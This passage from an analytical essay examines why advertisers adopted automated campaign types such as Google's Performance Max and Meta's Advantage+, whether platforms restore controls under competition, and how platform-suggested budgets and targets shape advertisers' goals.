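Google's conversion of Smart Shopping campaigns to Performance Max in 2022 accounts for most of Performance Max's early adoption. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q2 2024* (2024) found that most of the brands then using Performance Max had begun in the third quarter of 2022, when the conversions started. Smarter Ecommerce, which analysed more than 500 advertiser accounts, calls the market share that Performance Max gained almost overnight "arguably unearned". But many of these advertisers had already chosen Smart Shopping, a heavily automated product, at some point since 2018, and the forced conversion does not explain that choice.

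Google removed a second form of pressure in October 2024, when it began phasing out the rule that gave Performance Max priority over standard Shopping. Advertising specialist Thomas Eccel noted that the rule made a standard Shopping campaign wait until Performance Max ran out of budget, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Some of Performance Max's share therefore came from the rule rather than from budget decisions.

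The 16-point drop in early 2025 came soon after the rule ended, as we would expect if the rule had forced advertisers into Performance Max. But the share was back at 68 per cent by the autumn, even though the rule had not returned. In Smarter Ecommerce's accounts, Performance Max's share of spending peaked at just under 82 per cent in May 2024, five months before the rule ended, and then slipped by about 0.65 points a month. Another reason for the drop, according to Tinuiti, is that some advertisers wanted the extra controls that standard Shopping offers.

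Part of the decline may come from higher ROAS targets rather than from advertisers leaving. Smarter Ecommerce found that the median target in Performance Max had risen from about 4.7 to about 6.0. If bids move in inverse proportion to the target, as Google's Tal Akabas has said, that increase lowers them by about 22 per cent. A campaign that bids less wins fewer auctions and spends less, so its share can shrink even if the shop is just as committed to it.

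Others did leave, and gave results as their reason. Kirk Williams, who owns the agency ZATO, told Smarter Ecommerce that his team was moving clients towards Search and standard Shopping and was "simply following the numbers". KLOTA's *Swedish E-Commerce Study* (2026), however, found that Performance Max's share of the total Google Ads budget at 57 online shops in Sweden rose from 25.9 to 33.1 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025, which the agency credits to better returns. Neither agency describes a holdout test, so both were probably judging results by attributed sales.

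### What lost data explains

Tinuiti's figures do not fit the explanation that advertisers adopted automated campaigns mainly because of lost data. Meta lost more data than Google when Apple limited tracking, so automated campaigns should have spread furthest on Meta. But Advantage+ shopping campaigns fell from 38 per cent of Tinuiti's retail clients' Meta spending in the first quarter of 2025 to 27 per cent in the third, when Performance Max had 68 per cent of Google shopping ad spending. The Meta and Google percentages have different bases, because the Meta figure covers all of a retailer's ads there and the Google figure covers only shopping ads. Lost data still does not easily explain the fall on Meta, since Apple's policy did not change and these clients' Meta spending was growing. Meta also renamed Advantage+ shopping campaigns during 2025, which may have affected what Tinuiti counted.

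TikTok's automated format, Smart+, grew much faster. Its share of Tinuiti clients' spending on TikTok performance ads (those meant to produce an action such as a purchase) rose from 9 to 42 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2025. TikTok had announced Smart+ only in late 2024, more than three years after Apple's change, so the product's launch explains the timing better than the loss of data does.

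### Whether rival platforms give control back

Advertisers compete for customers, but platforms also compete for advertisers, and that could lead platforms to restore controls. In February 2026 OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT. By July the research firm Adthena had counted 7,378 advertisers there, according to PPC Land. By the end of June Google had begun letting selected buyers drop search partners and the Display Network from Performance Max. PPC Land infers that Google was making a small concession to dissatisfied advertisers who now had an alternative.

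Go Fish Digital reports that Google has not confirmed this and declined to explain the timing of the pilot. The dates also limit how much competition from ChatGPT can explain, because Google introduced brand exclusions in 2023, ended the priority rule in 2024, and added negative keywords and channel reports in 2025. Google credited advertisers' feedback when it announced some of these controls in August 2025. Its search advertising revenue rose by 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.27 billion, so a loss of business had not forced it to act.

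Competition from Google's own standard Shopping campaigns fits the earlier dates better. Money that moves to them stays with Google but reaches fewer of its other ad slots. In December 2025, video and other non-shopping ads took 39 per cent of Performance Max spending among Tinuiti's clients, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Google therefore has a reason to make Performance Max attractive to advertisers who could use standard Shopping instead. Ryan thinks Google added controls to defend a market share that was partly artificial. He also wonders whether Google is matching standard Shopping's features so that it can eventually justify withdrawing those campaigns.

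Giving advertisers back some control can lead them to delegate more. PMG's clients raised their spending on Performance Max after Google added reports and controls, although some had also run tests that favoured it. An advertiser who can block the worst placements may be willing to trust the software with more money. If these clients had stayed in Performance Max because they were forced to, the new controls should have reduced their spending.

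Controls also spread from one platform to another. In May 2025, Microsoft stopped giving its own Performance Max campaigns priority over standard Shopping campaigns, seven months after Google did the same. Microsoft's *New custom report builder and other product updates for June* explains the change in nearly the same words as Google's email.

Competition between platforms can also push them towards automation. Pinterest and Reddit have followed Google, Meta and TikTok in offering automated campaign types or tools. OpenAI's July changes let advertisers exclude locations, which gives them more control, but also added an option that bids for the clicks most likely to lead to a conversion. Skai's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Trends Report* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that Meta will overtake Google in advertising revenue in 2026, by $243.5 billion to $239.5 billion. Skai gives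 Advantage+ as one reason for Meta's growth, and if Google agrees, it has a motive to automate further.

Whether a platform gives users more control or makes setup easier may depend on which customers it fears losing. An agency can move a client's budget within days and knows which controls it wants. A shop owner without an advertising specialist is more likely to choose the product that is easiest to set up. Google has mostly returned controls that agencies asked for, and it left the automated features on by default for everyone else.

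*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, describes the process they predict as an effectively irreversible "systemic drift". Over the past three years, however, Google's advertisers have regained some control over channels, exclusions and reports while the software improved. The drift can therefore reverse for a time in one market, although bidding has remained automated.

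### Savers, who have no rivals

Assets at the five largest American robo-advisers grew more than ninefold between 2015 and 2020, and competition between savers explains little of this growth. When a saver's neighbour uses a robo-adviser, she loses no customers and is not outbid for an index fund. Savers evidently delegate for other reasons, such as better diversification or less work, and some advertisers must have the same reasons.

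Savers resemble a plumber with no marketing staff more than they resemble a large retailer. The Vanguard clients Rossi and Utkus studied had often left much of their money in cash, so the software could easily improve their portfolios. A retailer with its own marketing specialists starts from a better position, so it needs a stronger reason to give up control.

Competition does affect investing in other ways. Wealthfront cut its minimum deposit to compete with its rivals, and Schwab hid its charge to match its rivals' charges. Mercury's managers took more risk in the 1990s because clients compared them with other firms. In each case, competition put pressure on the firm managing the money, which affected the price or risk of what clients bought.

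### Who picks the number

In the garden-chair example, the shop has to let the software set its bids to keep up, but it gains nothing by letting someone else set the $20 value of a sale. If someone else enters $30, the software bids 60 cents for browsers and wins them at 50 cents, although they are worth only 40. The shop's profit falls from $75 to $25. Competition between advertisers therefore pushes them to delegate execution, but they lose profit if they let the goal drift from what a sale is worth to them.

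Platforms have their own reasons to help set the goal, and they now make it easy to accept a number they suggest. Google proposes daily budgets when an advertiser creates a campaign, and before its August 2026 bidding change it showed a banner that led to a tool with recommended targets. Google says it will not change anyone's targets or budgets itself. It told advertisers who wanted to keep their current results to set targets that matched their recent performance. But those results may not have been good for the business, since that depends on the advertiser's margins and on how many of the sales the ads caused.

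Google also advises advertisers to use "demand-led budgeting", which means giving campaigns more budget than they expect to spend so that only the target limits spending. This makes it more important to set the right target, because the budget no longer caps the damage if the target is too loose. Another option lets advertisers set a total budget for a period of 3 to 90 days and leave the timing of the spending to the software.

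Google's Performance Planner simulates the auctions of the past seven to ten days and suggests a budget or bid for each campaign. Since August 2026 advertisers have been able to apply these suggestions directly to live campaigns instead of transferring them to their accounts themselves. According to PPC Land (2026), they can review the list, deselect any campaign they want to leave alone, confirm the rest at once, and undo the changes afterwards.

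The planner may suggest cutting a campaign's budget to zero. Suppose a shop spends $70 a day advertising its bestsellers and $30 a day on a new range that has hardly sold yet. If the goal is the most conversions this month, the planner may well move the $30 to the bestsellers. The owner may have been willing to pay for a slow start. She can keep the campaign by deselecting it, but only if she notices that the suggested change would end her launch.

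Google's tests offer similar shortcuts. An advertiser testing AI Max can choose at the start to have Google apply the new settings automatically if the results are favourable. Google's *Retailer best practices for AI-powered Performance Max campaigns* describes a one-click experiment that builds a Performance Max campaign from a standard Shopping campaign and can then replace the Shopping campaign with the new one. In both cases the advertiser agrees to the switch, but Google designs the test and counts the conversions that determine the result.

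The rise in ROAS targets from 4.7 to 6.0 is the best sign that advertisers still choose their own numbers. A higher target usually means less spending, so Google had little reason to encourage it. However, those accounts probably belong to retailers with specialists or hired help, and a shop owner working alone may be more inclined to accept the suggested numbers. Google could show how often advertisers accept its suggested budgets and targets unchanged. When it added the button that applies the planner's suggestions, it published no figure for the accuracy of the forecasts behind them.
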